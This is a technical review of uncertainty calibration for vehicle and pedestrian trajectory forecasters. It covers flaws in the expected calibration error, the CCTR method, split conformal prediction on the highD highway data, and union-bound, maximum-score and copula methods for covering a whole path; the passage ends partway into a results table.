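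Multiplying every forecast's variance by the same factor cannot correct errors in opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's forecasts have twice the correct variance and the rest have half the correct variance. The best common factor, or temperature, is 1.25, which raises overall coverage of the 95 percent regions from 89 to 92 percent. But it enlarges the regions that were already too large, and those that were too small still cover only 85 percent. Multiplying the variance by 0.5 in the first group and by 2 in the second would correct both.

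Cao and colleagues gave a similar reason for their method, Customized Calibration Temperature with Regularizer (CCTR). They reported that most predictions were overconfident but 14.37 percent were underconfident, so a correction had to enlarge some variances and shrink others. CCTR uses a small network to produce a separate scaling factor for each car, coordinate and future time step. The network's inputs are overhead images of the observed traffic and lanes, along with each car's speed, acceleration, distance to its neighbours and number of nearby cars. CCTR also adds a term to the forecaster's training loss that pulls each predicted variance towards the squared error.

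*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) adjusts the temperature for each input with far fewer parameters. It learns one base temperature for each horizon and two weights that raise the temperature when the input looks unusual. For ordinary inputs, the method reduces to standard temperature scaling.

The table shows results for HiVT. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the original, temperature-scaled and uniform distributions. The planning error is the distance between the planned route and the human driver's route.

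| Correction | ECE | Maximum error | Planning error, route-sampling planner | Planning error, neural planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1488 | 0.2196 | 7.90 | 3.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.1425 | 0.2142 | 6.35 | 2.58 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1402 | 0.2115 | 6.16 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.1406 | 0.2087 | 5.86 | 2.28 |
| CCTR | 0.1295 | 0.1986 | 4.33 | 2.01 |

CCTR scored best for all five networks, but even its ECE never fell below 0.129. That would be poor if a calibrated forecast scored zero.

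### What a perfectly calibrated forecast would score

The following calculation does not come from Cao and colleagues. Suppose a forecast is perfectly calibrated and its errors in x and y are independent. The true x lies below its p-quantile with probability p, and so does the true y. Both do so with probability p × p, so C(p) = p² instead of p. At the 50 percent level, only a quarter of the cases count, although nothing is wrong with the forecast. Over all levels, the expected calibration error is

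ECE = ∫₀¹ (p − p²) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

A perfect forecast's curve lies below the diagonal by p − p² at every level p between 0 and 1. The gap is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The perfect forecast's scores are slightly worse than those of the five networks.

In practice, ECE averages over a finite set of levels, and Cao and his co-authors do not state which ones they used. For the same perfect forecast, ECE would be 0.150 with eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and 0.183 with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

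Correlation between the errors also changes the scores. If each coordinate is a calibrated Gaussian and the two errors have correlation ρ, then

ECE = 1/4 − arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) ÷ 2π

maximum error = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

With ρ = 0.19, these formulas give 0.1486 and 0.2196, almost exactly HiVT's scores of 0.1488 and 0.2196. This match does not prove that HiVT was calibrated, because a different mixture of faults can produce similar scores. The next table compares several Gaussian forecasts, in which the errors in x and y are independent except in the second row.

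| Forecast | ECE | Maximum error | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 0.167 | 0.250 | 95% |
| Each coordinate calibrated, error correlation 0.19 | 0.149 | 0.220 | 95% |
| Standard deviations 20% too small, mean slightly too high in x and y | 0.154 | 0.217 | 85% |
| Standard deviations half the correct size | 0.218 | 0.363 | 53% |
| Standard deviations 1.5 times the correct size | 0.141 | 0.276 | 99.9% |

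In the third row, the forecast's mean is too high by a tenth of the true standard deviation in each coordinate. That forecast has nearly the same scores as LaneGCN (0.154 and 0.221), and its 95 percent region misses 15 percent of the cars. The second-row forecast has similar scores, but its region has the right coverage. The last forecast has a better ECE than the perfect one, even though its regions have more than twice the proper area.

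The score also depends on the car's direction on the map. Suppose a forecast is exactly right, with a standard deviation of 1 metre along the road and 0.4 metres across it. If the car drives east, the errors in x and y are independent and the ECE is 0.167. If it drives northeast, the two errors tend to have the same sign, because the error along the road is larger, and the ECE falls to 0.085. If it drives southeast, they tend to have opposite signs and the ECE rises to 0.228. The forecast ellipse contains the same share of true positions in all three cases.

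This makes the results for speed and horizon hard to interpret. At higher speeds and longer horizons, a car's errors tend to stretch along the road, which can change the correlation between x and y without changing calibration. Speed and horizon may still affect calibration, but testing this requires a score that does not depend on the map's orientation. In the earlier test of Trajectron++ on nuScenes, coverage for cars rose slightly as the horizon lengthened.

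When a forecast of a single coordinate is calibrated, the probability it assigns to values at or below the true one is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two or more coordinates, the equivalent is the probability that all of them are at or below their true values. *Copula Calibration* (2013) explains that this probability generally is not spread evenly, and that its distribution depends on how the coordinates vary together. For two independent coordinates and a perfect forecast, it is below 0.5 in 85 percent of cases. The paper therefore proposes a corrected value that accounts for this dependence. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) recommends checking each coordinate separately and then using the corrected value to check the dependence between them.

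### Which count answers the 95 percent question?

A one-sided curve is valid for a single coordinate, but overconfidence puts only its upper half below the diagonal. If the predicted standard deviation is too small, the forecast's tails are too short, so too many true values fall below the low quantiles and too few below the high ones. The curve then starts above the diagonal, crosses it at 50 percent and ends below it. If the entire curve is below the diagonal, the true values are generally higher than predicted.

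A central interval leaves out equal probability on each side, so the central 95 percent interval runs from the 2.5 percent quantile to the 97.5 percent quantile. If a forecast is correctly centred but too narrow, the curve for central intervals lies below the diagonal at every level. The table shows what each count gives when the standard deviations are half their correct size. The last column applies the count used by Cao and colleagues to a perfect forecast.

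| Nominal level | One coordinate below its quantile | One coordinate in its central interval | Position in the ellipse | Both coordinates below their quantiles | Both below, perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2.5% | 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 37% | 13% | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 75% | 63% | 43% | 29% | 40% | 56% |
| 95% | 79% | 67% | 53% | 63% | 90% |

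At the 50 percent level, the count of both coordinates cannot distinguish the two forecasts. At 5 and 25 percent, the overconfident forecast's count is closer to the nominal level than the perfect forecast's.

Testing a 95 percent region requires counting the positions inside it, as in the ellipse column. *UQ-Loc* does the equivalent in three dimensions at 19 levels from 5 to 95 percent, so a perfect forecast has an ECE of zero. Central intervals can also form a rectangular region, but two independent 95 percent intervals contain both coordinates only 90 percent of the time. Each interval would need a level of 97.5 percent for the rectangle to reach 95 percent.

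HiVT forecasts each coordinate with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the ellipse is not its smallest 95 percent region. For independent Laplace coordinates with scales bₓ and b_y, points of equal density form a diamond. The region consists of all positions with

|error in x| ÷ bₓ + |error in y| ÷ b_y ≤ 4.74

### What remains of the evidence for overconfidence

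Some of the paper's evidence does not depend on the level of its ECE. Temperature scaling lowered both scores for all five networks, by at most 0.007. For an unbiased forecast with independent Gaussian errors, any change to variances that are already correct would increase the maximum error. Enlarging variances that are slightly too small would lower both scores. The drops are therefore consistent with mild overconfidence but too small to show much about the coverage of a 95 percent region.

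About 13 percent of CCTR's learned factors were below one, so the rest left the variance unchanged or enlarged it. The network learned these factors by minimizing NLL on separate data, so they are better evidence that the variances were too small. However, CCTR's additional training term may have caused part of this underestimate. For a single coordinate, the term is smallest on average when the predicted variance equals the median squared error, which for Gaussian errors is only 45 percent of the true variance. Some factors above one may only undo this effect. The paper does not report how large the factors were.

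Cao and his co-authors report that 14.37 percent of predictions were underconfident, but the figure is difficult to use because they do not explain how they identified those predictions. One outcome cannot show that a forecast's spread was too large, since even a calibrated Gaussian forecast has an error smaller than its standard deviation 68 percent of the time. If they counted a prediction as underconfident whenever its squared error was below the predicted variance, a share of only 14 percent would indicate severe overconfidence.

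The normalized calibration error measures how far squared errors differ from the predicted variances, relative to those variances. The paper reports values of about 0.13 for the uncorrected networks. But by the printed formula, a perfectly calibrated Gaussian would score at least 0.97, and rescaling its variances could not bring the score below 0.75. The published values must therefore come from a different calculation or from errors that are far from Gaussian.

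For ED-LSTM, the researchers also checked whether forecasts with larger predicted variances had larger errors. They sorted the forecasts by variance, divided them into ten groups and correlated the groups' average variances with their average displacement errors. The correlation was −0.01 for the original model and 0.95 with CCTR, so CCTR made the variances much more useful for identifying unreliable forecasts. However, a correlation between ten group averages can be much higher than one between individual forecasts. It also does not show whether the regions are the right size, because multiplying every variance by ten would leave it unchanged.

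CCTR also reduced planning error. The headline improvement of 17 to 46 percent comes from ED-LSTM with the route-sampling planner, where CCTR cut the error by 46 percent compared with the uncorrected forecast and by 17 percent compared with the best rival correction. With the neural planner, CCTR's advantage over the best rival was 6 to 12 percent. For HiVT, ordinary temperature scaling achieved nearly half of CCTR's total reduction in planning error with either planner.

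The planners treated a one-sigma oval around each predicted position as the area where the car might be. For a calibrated Gaussian, that oval contains the true position only 39 percent of the time, so enlarging it could improve routes even if the original variance was correct. The planning error measures how much a route differs from a human driver's, not whether it leads to collisions.

It is also unclear which forecast the calibration test used when a network produced several paths. Cao and his co-authors list average and final displacement errors of 0.69 and 1.04 metres for HiVT. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors on Argoverse, 0.62 and 1.07 metres, for the HiVT path closest to the true one, but 1.85 and 4.10 metres when all HiVT's paths are weighted by probability. If the calibration test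 also used the closest path, it would have underestimated the errors a vehicle faces.

### Later tests of car forecasters

Marvi and colleagues report an ECE of 0.04 for HiVT on the same dataset, about a quarter of the figure in the *CCTR* paper. Their score compares the probability assigned to each path with how often that path turns out to be correct. These probabilities can be accurate even when the regions around each path are the wrong size, so the lower score doesn't show that the regions are better. Their own method, which predicts how uncertain the probabilities are, reduced the score to 0.00. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) also uses ECE for the probabilities of whole trajectories.

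Wu and colleagues studied a reason path probabilities can be misleading. Many car forecasters generate 64 paths but train only the one closest to the true path, which splits the probability of one likely manoeuvre among many similar paths. If a right turn has a probability of 60 percent and the model splits it evenly among 20 paths, each gets only 3 percent, and a planner that keeps the five most probable paths may discard all 20.

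On nuScenes, keeping the five most probable of the 64 paths from a network called Wayformer gave a final error of 8.29 metres for the closest path. Merging the 64 paths into five groups reduced this error to 3.05 metres. Wu and colleagues also retrained the probabilities so that nearby paths shared credit for the true outcome, leaving the paths and their Gaussians unchanged. The average NLL of the five most probable paths fell from 4,404 to 1,796, so some of the poor fit came from the probabilities. The NLL is still very high, however, so the true paths must often have been far outside the selected Gaussians.

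Regions can also have the wrong shape. When Knoche and colleagues applied their end-point test to a network called QCNet, the six end points chosen from its predicted distribution had a much larger error than QCNet's original six, which suggests that the distribution was wrong. They attribute this to QCNet aligning its uncertainty with the car's last observed heading. When the road curves, the region's long axis no longer follows the car's movement, and the network makes the region wider and rounder to compensate.

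Suppose the true spread is 1 metre along the road and 0.4 metres across it, and the car has turned by 45 degrees. The best-fitting Gaussian aligned with the old heading has a standard deviation of 0.76 metres in both directions. Its 95 percent region covers 45 percent more area than the correct one but contains the true position only about 93 percent of the time. Knoche and colleagues' finding therefore differs from the general overconfidence reported in 2024, because a region can be too large in one direction and too small in another.

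Many new models are still not tested for coverage. Raftari, Ebrahimi Soorchaei and Fallah (2026), in *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction*, forecast car paths with a mixture of Gaussians and evaluate the forecasts on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They report the displacement errors of the predicted path closest to the true one, and the miss rate, which is the share of cases where no predicted end point falls within a set distance of the true one. None of these scores uses the size of the predicted regions. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) also finds that researchers have paid little attention to calibration in motion prediction.

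*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) reports coverage on Argoverse 2 for three kinds of region for complete six-second paths, with a nominal level of 90 percent. All three had coverage between 90.0 and 90.1 percent, but Zhang and Alanwar had already resized the regions with conformal prediction, so these figures do not measure the calibration of the original forecasts. The largest regions had about 10¹⁶ times the volume of the smallest. This ratio multiplies differences across 24 dimensions, two coordinates at each of 12 steps, and corresponds to a factor of nearly five per dimension.

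## Highway forecasts on highD: resizing regions with held-out errors

In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn use split conformal prediction to resize forecast regions for cars on German highways. They report coverage before and after resizing.

The data come from highD. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, used a drone hovering beside highways to record traffic at six locations around Cologne. Their 16.5 hours of recordings include 110,000 vehicles but only 5,600 complete lane changes, so a network trained on all of them would learn mostly to predict that cars stay in their lane. Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn (2025), in *X-TRACK*, selected 13,722 eight-second scenarios from these recordings so that lane keeping and lane changes were equally common.

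Chugh and Dorn prepared the data in the same way. They used 9,604 scenarios for training, 686 for validation, 685 for calibration and 2,747 for testing. The model takes three seconds of traffic as input and forecasts the next five, at 25 steps per second, so each forecast has 125 steps.

### How the model obtains its spread

The underlying network, X-TRACK, predicts a car's acceleration a along its direction of travel and its yaw rate ω, which is how fast its heading changes. Equations of motion then turn these into a position (x, y), a speed v and a heading ψ. For a time step Δt of 0.04 seconds, they are

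xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + v cos ψ Δt + (a cos ψ − ωv sin ψ) Δt²/2

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + v sin ψ Δt + (a sin ψ + ωv cos ψ) Δt²/2

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + a Δt and ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + ω Δt

In the new version, the network predicts a mean and a variance for the acceleration a and the yaw rate ω at every step. Chugh and Dorn draw 16 random sequences of a and ω from these distributions and run each through the equations. They then compute a covariance matrix for the position at each step from the 16 paths.

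They draw the random values independently at each step, which causes the same problem as the covariance rule of Trajectron++. If a driver accelerates by 0.1 m/s² more than predicted for five seconds, the car ends up 1.25 metres ahead of the forecast. If the model instead draws an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² at each of the 125 steps, most of the errors cancel and the predicted standard deviation of the position is only 0.13 metres.

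The network can compensate by predicting larger variances, because its training loss includes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the positions. But position errors from a constant acceleration error grow with the square of time, while those from independent errors grow with time to the power 1.5. If the network used one variance for all steps and got the spread right at 5 seconds, its regions at 1 second would be 2.2 times as wide as they should be. To avoid this, it would have to change the variance from step to step.

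The model's second source of spread is uncertainty about the network. In a deep ensemble, researchers train several networks separately and combine their forecasts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks that start from different random weights, each predicting a mean and a variance. The combined variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the five means.

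For example, suppose five networks predict that a car will be 149, 149.5, 150, 150.5 and 151 metres down the road, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the five predicted positions is 0.5, so the combined standard deviation is √1.5 = 1.22 metres. Disagreement between the networks alone would give 0.71 metres. In a test on artificial data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that disagreement alone was a worse measure of uncertainty than a learned variance.

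Five networks are also too few to estimate an ellipse from their disagreement. Suppose the true position is simply one more random draw from the same Gaussian distribution as the n predictions. An ellipse with the usual threshold of 5.99, calculated from the mean and covariance of those predictions, contains the true position with probability

1 − (1 + 5.99/(n + 1))^(−(n − 2)/2)

This is 65 percent for five predictions and 90 percent for 20. The full method avoids much of this problem because its five networks, each with 16 random sequences, give 80 paths in total.

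Dropout is an alternative to an ensemble and needs less computation. It switches off a randomly chosen share of a network's units, normally only during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on during forecasting and repeating the forecast gives an approximate measure of the network's uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn make 20 such runs, switching off 15 to 20 percent of the units at several points in the network, and draw 16 random sequences in each run.

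### Split conformal prediction

Neither source of spread guarantees correct coverage, so split conformal prediction replaces the chi-squared threshold with one taken from errors on held-out data. The following steps produce a 95 percent region for one time step.

1. Train the network without the 685 calibration cases, then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance d between the forecast and the true position in each calibration case.
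3. Sort the 685 distances and call the 652nd smallest q. The rank is 0.95 × (685 + 1) = 651.7, rounded up.
4. For a new car, draw the ellipse containing every position with d ≤ q.

Chugh and Dorn repeat this for all 125 steps, so each step has its own q. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, q would be √5.99, or about 2.45. A larger q enlarges the usual 95 percent ellipse and a smaller one shrinks it, without changing its centre or proportions. Separate q values can shrink regions that are too large at 1 second and enlarge those that are too small at 5 seconds.

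The ten pedestrians in the earlier counting example show how the rank works. For a 90 percent region, the rank is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold for d² is the largest of the ten values, 9.8, instead of the Gaussian 4.61. This makes the ellipse 46 percent longer along each axis. For a 95 percent region, the rank would be 11, but there are only ten values, so no finite region has guaranteed coverage. That level requires at least 19 calibration cases.

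### Why the method gives the right average coverage

The guarantee depends on the calibration and test cases being exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of cases exchangeable if every reordering has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent.

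Suppose a new car's distance joins the 685 calibration distances. If all 686 cases are exchangeable and no two distances are equal, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 686. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 652 or lower, so

coverage = 652 ÷ 686 = 95.04 percent

The rank calculation uses 686 instead of 685 because it includes the new car. With the 651st smallest distance, coverage would be 94.9 percent, just below the target.

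This argument does not require Gaussian errors, a good forecast or a large calibration set. A network that always predicted the wrong lane would still get 95 percent coverage, but with very large regions. The argument fails if the researchers calibrate on their training cases, because a network usually makes smaller errors on those than on new ones.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 95 percent guarantee holds only for the mix of situations in the calibration data. *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar selection from highD, with equal numbers of cars staying in their lane, moving left and moving right. Suppose the regions cover 99 percent of cars that stay in their lane and 93 percent of cars that change lanes. Overall coverage would be 95 percent in this selection,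 but 98.7 percent in ordinary traffic with 5 percent lane changes.

A separate q for each group would guarantee the average coverage within that group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes this method for groups that are known from the input. A forecaster cannot apply it directly to lane changes, because Neumeier and colleagues label each scenario by what the car does afterwards, but could instead group cars by something already visible, such as sideways speed.

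Coverage also depends on which cases are in the calibration set. With 685 independent cases, true coverage varies around 95 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the calibration 1,000 times on nuScenes, using different random splits and a target of 90 percent. Average coverage met the target, but only 55 percent of the individual calibrations did. A user who wants a 90 percent chance of reaching 95 percent coverage with 685 cases would need to use the 659th smallest distance instead of the 652nd.

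The highD scenarios may not be independent. At least 6,861 of the 13,722 scenarios contain a lane change, but the recordings contain only 5,600 complete lane changes. Chugh and colleagues must therefore have included partly recorded lane changes or taken several scenarios from the same lane change. In the second case, both the calibration and the test scenarios could include near-copies of training scenarios. If so, measured coverage would still be close to 95 percent, but coverage would be lower for cars absent from the training data.

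Krajewski and his co-authors filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the guarantee does not extend to rain or darkness. It also applies to each time step separately, so fewer than 95 percent of cars may stay inside their regions for all 125 steps.

### Results on highD

The table compares the ensemble and dropout versions. Width is the full extent of the ellipse along each coordinate axis, averaged over both axes and all time steps. The expected calibration error (ECE) here uses 19 levels from 5 to 95 percent.

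| | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | 0.44 m | 0.54 m |
| Displacement error at 5 s | 1.49 m | 1.79 m |
| Coverage before resizing, reported for the 95% level | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Coverage after resizing | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Width before resizing | 1.57 m | 2.24 m |
| Width after resizing | 2.11 m | 2.61 m |
| ECE before resizing | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ECE after resizing | 0.11 | 0.11 |

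After resizing, both coverage results are within 0.7 percentage points of the 95.04 percent that the theory predicts. That gap is smaller than the standard error of about 0.9 points at a single time step, which comes from chance differences in the calibration and test sets. The ensemble's regions are on average 19 percent narrower than the dropout version's, at almost the same coverage. But the average width is a poor guide to the width at any one horizon, since the ensemble's root-mean-square error grows from 0.04 metres at 1 second to 1.87 metres at 5 seconds.

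Resizing at the 95 percent level does not correct the other levels. After resizing, the average gap over the 19 levels is still 11 points for both versions. A 50 percent region with guaranteed coverage would need its own threshold, the 343rd smallest distance.

### Were the original regions overconfident?

Chugh and Dorn describe the original reliability curves as above the diagonal at most levels and close to it near 95 percent. This conflicts with the figures of 62.0 and 67.5 percent, which suggest that the original forecasts were severely overconfident and that resizing repaired them. If the 95 percent region covered only 62 percent of positions, the curve would be 33 points below the diagonal at that level.

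The predicted variances are also evidence against severe overconfidence. If too small a spread were the only fault, 62 percent coverage at the 95 percent level would mean that the average squared error was about three times the predicted variance. The ensemble's predicted variance averaged 0.75 m², so its average squared error would be about 2.3 m². The root-mean-square errors reported for 1 to 5 seconds imply an average of only about 0.6 m². A few forecasts with very large variances could distort this comparison, but the gap is large.

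Chugh and Dorn also tested two ensembles that used only the disagreement among networks, without the predicted noise in acceleration and yaw rate. For the ensemble whose five networks differed slightly in design, they report 42.4 percent coverage at the 95 percent level and an ECE of 0.08, two figures that contradict each other.

A region at a higher nominal level contains every region at a lower level, so coverage cannot fall as the level rises. If coverage is 42.4 percent at the 95 percent level, it is at most 42.4 percent at every lower level. The gap is therefore at least 2.6 points at the 45 percent level, 7.6 points at 50 percent, and so on up to 52.6 points at 95 percent. These eleven levels average 70 percent, so their gaps add up to at least

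11 × (0.70 − 0.424) = 3.036

Even if coverage were perfect at the eight lower levels, the ECE would be at least 3.036 ÷ 19 = 0.16, twice the reported value. For the other ensemble, whose networks had identical designs, the reported coverage of 25.2 percent implies an ECE of at least 0.27, but the reported ECE is 0.25. The same test does not rule out the reported ECEs for the two full models, whose minimums are 0.07 and 0.05.

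A likely explanation is that the "before" figures count positions inside the one-sigma ellipse, though this is only an inference. The paper's formula multiplies the covariance by q² and counts a position as inside the resized region if its new squared distance is at most 1. The same test on the original covariance would count positions with d² ≤ 1, which are those inside the one-sigma ellipse, whose nominal level is 39 percent.

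On this reading, ideal one-sigma coverage is 39 percent, so the full models, with 62.0 and 67.5 percent, would be clearly underconfident, which agrees with curves above the diagonal. Coverage of 42.4 percent would be close to ideal, which is consistent with an ECE of 0.08, while 25.2 percent would still indicate overconfidence. In the idealized example of five predictions and one more draw, the one-sigma ellipse has 21 percent coverage and the ECE is 0.21, similar to the reported 25.2 percent and 0.25.

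The reported widths do not fit this explanation. By the paper's definition, the average width of a one-sigma ellipse is the average of σₓ + σᵧ. The ensemble's average total variance before resizing is 0.75 m², so its average width cannot exceed √(2 × 0.75) = 1.22 metres, but the table gives 1.57 metres. The dropout version's reported width of 2.24 metres also exceeds its limit of 1.62 metres. These widths must belong to a larger ellipse, possibly the 95 percent one, so the paper may have paired the coverage of one region with the width of another.

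If so, the ensemble's original regions were too large at low levels and perhaps somewhat too small at 95 percent, since resizing widened them by about a third on average. Chugh and Dorn plan to release their code when the paper is accepted, which would let others check which ellipse they counted.

Anyone who uses the original forecasts needs to know which ellipse the 62 percent coverage refers to. If it were the 95 percent ellipse and the spread were the only fault, the standard deviations would need to be 76 percent larger. If it is the one-sigma ellipse, that correction would enlarge regions that are already too large at low levels.

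Authors should therefore state the region, nominal level and horizon for every coverage figure, and whether they resized the region before measuring coverage. A complete description would be "the original ellipse with d² ≤ 5.99, nominally 95 percent, at 5 seconds", plus how many of the 2,747 test positions fell inside it.

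## Keeping the whole path inside: from single steps to complete trajectories

The resized highway regions contain about 95 percent of cars at a given time step, but a car inside at one step can be outside at the next. For twelve-step pedestrian forecasts, whole-path coverage is 54 percent if misses at different steps are independent and 95 percent if the same people are outside at every step, as calculated earlier. A planner that checks a route against all twelve regions depends on whole-path coverage.

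Where coverage falls between these limits depends on how long a miss lasts. Suppose 5 percent of pedestrians are outside their regions at every step, and a pedestrian who is outside has probability s of still being outside at the next step. To keep the share outside constant, those inside must leave with probability a = 0.05(1 − s) ÷ 0.95 at each step. Whole-path coverage is then 0.95 × (1 − a)¹¹.

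| Chance that a miss continues at the next step (s) | Whole-path coverage of twelve 95% regions |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | 54% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Real misses tend to last because position errors accumulate. If every step adds an independent error to the position, the errors at step j and a later step k have a correlation of √(j/k), which is 0.96 for steps 11 and 12 but only 0.29 for steps 1 and 12. A constant error in walking speed raises all these correlations to 1. Noise in the recorded positions lowers them because it differs at every step.

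### A planner with a whole-path guarantee

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot planner with a safety guarantee for a complete run. A Social-LSTM forecasts the pedestrians' positions, and split conformal prediction uses errors on held-out paths to draw a circle around each forecast position. The planner must keep the robot at least a chosen safety distance outside every circle, so the robot stays at least that far from the pedestrians as long as they remain inside their circles.

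To cover the whole path, the researchers use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a path has T steps and the region at each step misses with probability 0.05/T, at most 5 percent of paths leave their regions at any step. This holds regardless of how misses at different steps depend on each other.

With twelve steps, each region needs a level of 1 − 0.05/12, or 99.58 percent. Conformal prediction then requires at least 12/0.05 − 1 = 239 calibration paths, compared with 19 for a single 95 percent region. For a Gaussian forecast, the threshold for d² rises from 5.99 to −2 ln(0.05/12) = 10.96. The radius grows by 35 percent, from 2.45 to 3.31 standard deviations, and the area grows by 83 percent.

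If misses are independent, almost all of this increase is needed, because twelve regions at 99.58 percent contain the whole path 95.1 percent of the time. If a miss has an 80 percent chance of continuing at the next step, the same regions contain the whole path 98.7 percent of the time, and a radius of 2.88 standard deviations would be enough for 95 percent.

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the planner on three pedestrians simulated with ORCA, a program for crowd movement. They used 2,000 paths for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each run had 20 steps of an eighth of a second, so each region needed a level of 99.75 percent. The radius of each region was therefore the fifth largest of the 2,000 calibration errors.

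The regions contained the complete path in 498 of the 500 test cases, or 99.6 percent, compared with the guaranteed 95 percent. If every step had missed as often as its level allows, the test would have had about 25 single-step misses. Only two paths left their regions, which suggests that misses were concentrated in very few paths and that smaller circles would have been enough.

In the second test, a car crossed an intersection among four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance in only one of 100 test runs. The regions predicted one step ahead contained the pedestrians 99.985 percent of the time, compared with a guaranteed 99.83 percent.

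Each of these runs lasted 30 seconds with two planning steps per second, for a total of 60 steps. Because they had only 1,500 calibration paths, the researchers divided the 5 percent error rate by 30 rather than 60. By the union bound, this guarantees only 90 percent coverage for a full run, rather than 95.

They also used the smallest radius they had found for each horizon and let the planner relax the distance rule when no route satisfied it. Both changes violate the conditions of the proof. One violation in 100 runs is a good result, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

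### One threshold for the complete path

One can give each calibration path a single score instead of dividing the 5 percent among the steps. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) compares this method with the union bound. For a pedestrian forecast, the single-score method works as follows.

1. Divide the error at each step by the predicted spread at that step.
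2. Record the largest of the twelve scaled errors as the path's score.
3. Sort the scores of all calibration paths and take the usual conformal threshold q, for example the 950th smallest of 999.
4. At every step, draw the region containing all positions with a scaled error of at most q.

A new path stays inside all twelve regions exactly when its largest scaled error is at most q, and the probability of this is at least 95 percent. The method needs only 19 calibration paths, regardless of the number of steps. For Gaussian forecasts with the right spread, q is 2.45 if the misses at different steps coincide and 3.30 if they are independent, so the regions are only as large as the dependence between steps requires.

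The weakness of this method is that it uses one threshold for all the steps. Without scaling, the largest error nearly always comes from the last step, and the region at 0.4 seconds becomes as large as the one at 4.8 seconds. A poor estimate of the spread causes a milder form of the same problem.

In the earlier example of a constant velocity error, the predicted spread is correct at step 1, but at step 12 it is less than a third of what it should be. So every path's largest scaled error occurs at the last step. The threshold that corrects step 12 makes the region at step 1 about 3.5 times as wide as it should be.

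Copula methods model the dependence between steps directly. A copula is a function that gives the probability that several quantities all lie below their own quantiles. Here it is used to find a common level u such that a path has a 95 percent chance of staying within the u-quantile of the errors at every step. If misses coincide, u is 95 percent, and if they are independent, it is 99.57 percent. One can estimate u by replacing each error with its rank among the held-out errors at the same step and taking the highest rank along each path. This is the maximum-score method with ranks in place of scaled errors, so it does not need a good estimate of the spread.

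The next table applies these methods to the example with the constant velocity error, where the misses coincide.

| Method | Radius at step 1 | Radius at step 12 | Whole-path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% regions | 0.24 m | 2.94 m | 95% |
| Union bound | 0.33 m | 3.97 m | 99.6% |
| Largest scaled error | 0.85 m | 2.94 m | 95% |
| Copula | 0.24 m | 2.94 m | 95% |

The copula method gives the smallest regions that reach 95 percent at both steps, but it needs more data. Keeping the guarantee exact requires estimating the ranks on one set of held-out paths and the level u on another. If u is close to 99.57 percent, the first set needs well over 200 paths to locate that quantile at each step. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* that the existing alternatives to fixed shapes, including copulas, either guarantee coverage only approximately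 or need such separate data.

Lützow and colleagues also improve the union bound without a model of the dependence. When one calibration path has extreme errors at several steps, the union bound counts that path against the allowance for each of those steps. Their method chooses all the limits together and always discards different paths. They prove that the resulting rectangular regions lie inside those from the union bound. The minimum number of calibration paths is unchanged, at 239 for twelve limits.

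### Measured costs in region size

Weisman and colleagues tested the union bound and the maximum score on simulated systems with a single coordinate, which a Kalman filter tracked for 100 steps. They aimed to miss at most 5 percent of complete paths. The union bound needs 1,999 calibration paths at that length, so they used a dataset of 10,000 paths for it and a dataset of 1,000 for the maximum score.

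| Simulated system | Paths missed, filter's own spread with union bound | Paths missed, conformal with union bound | Paths missed, conformal with maximum score | Extra width of conformal union bound over maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
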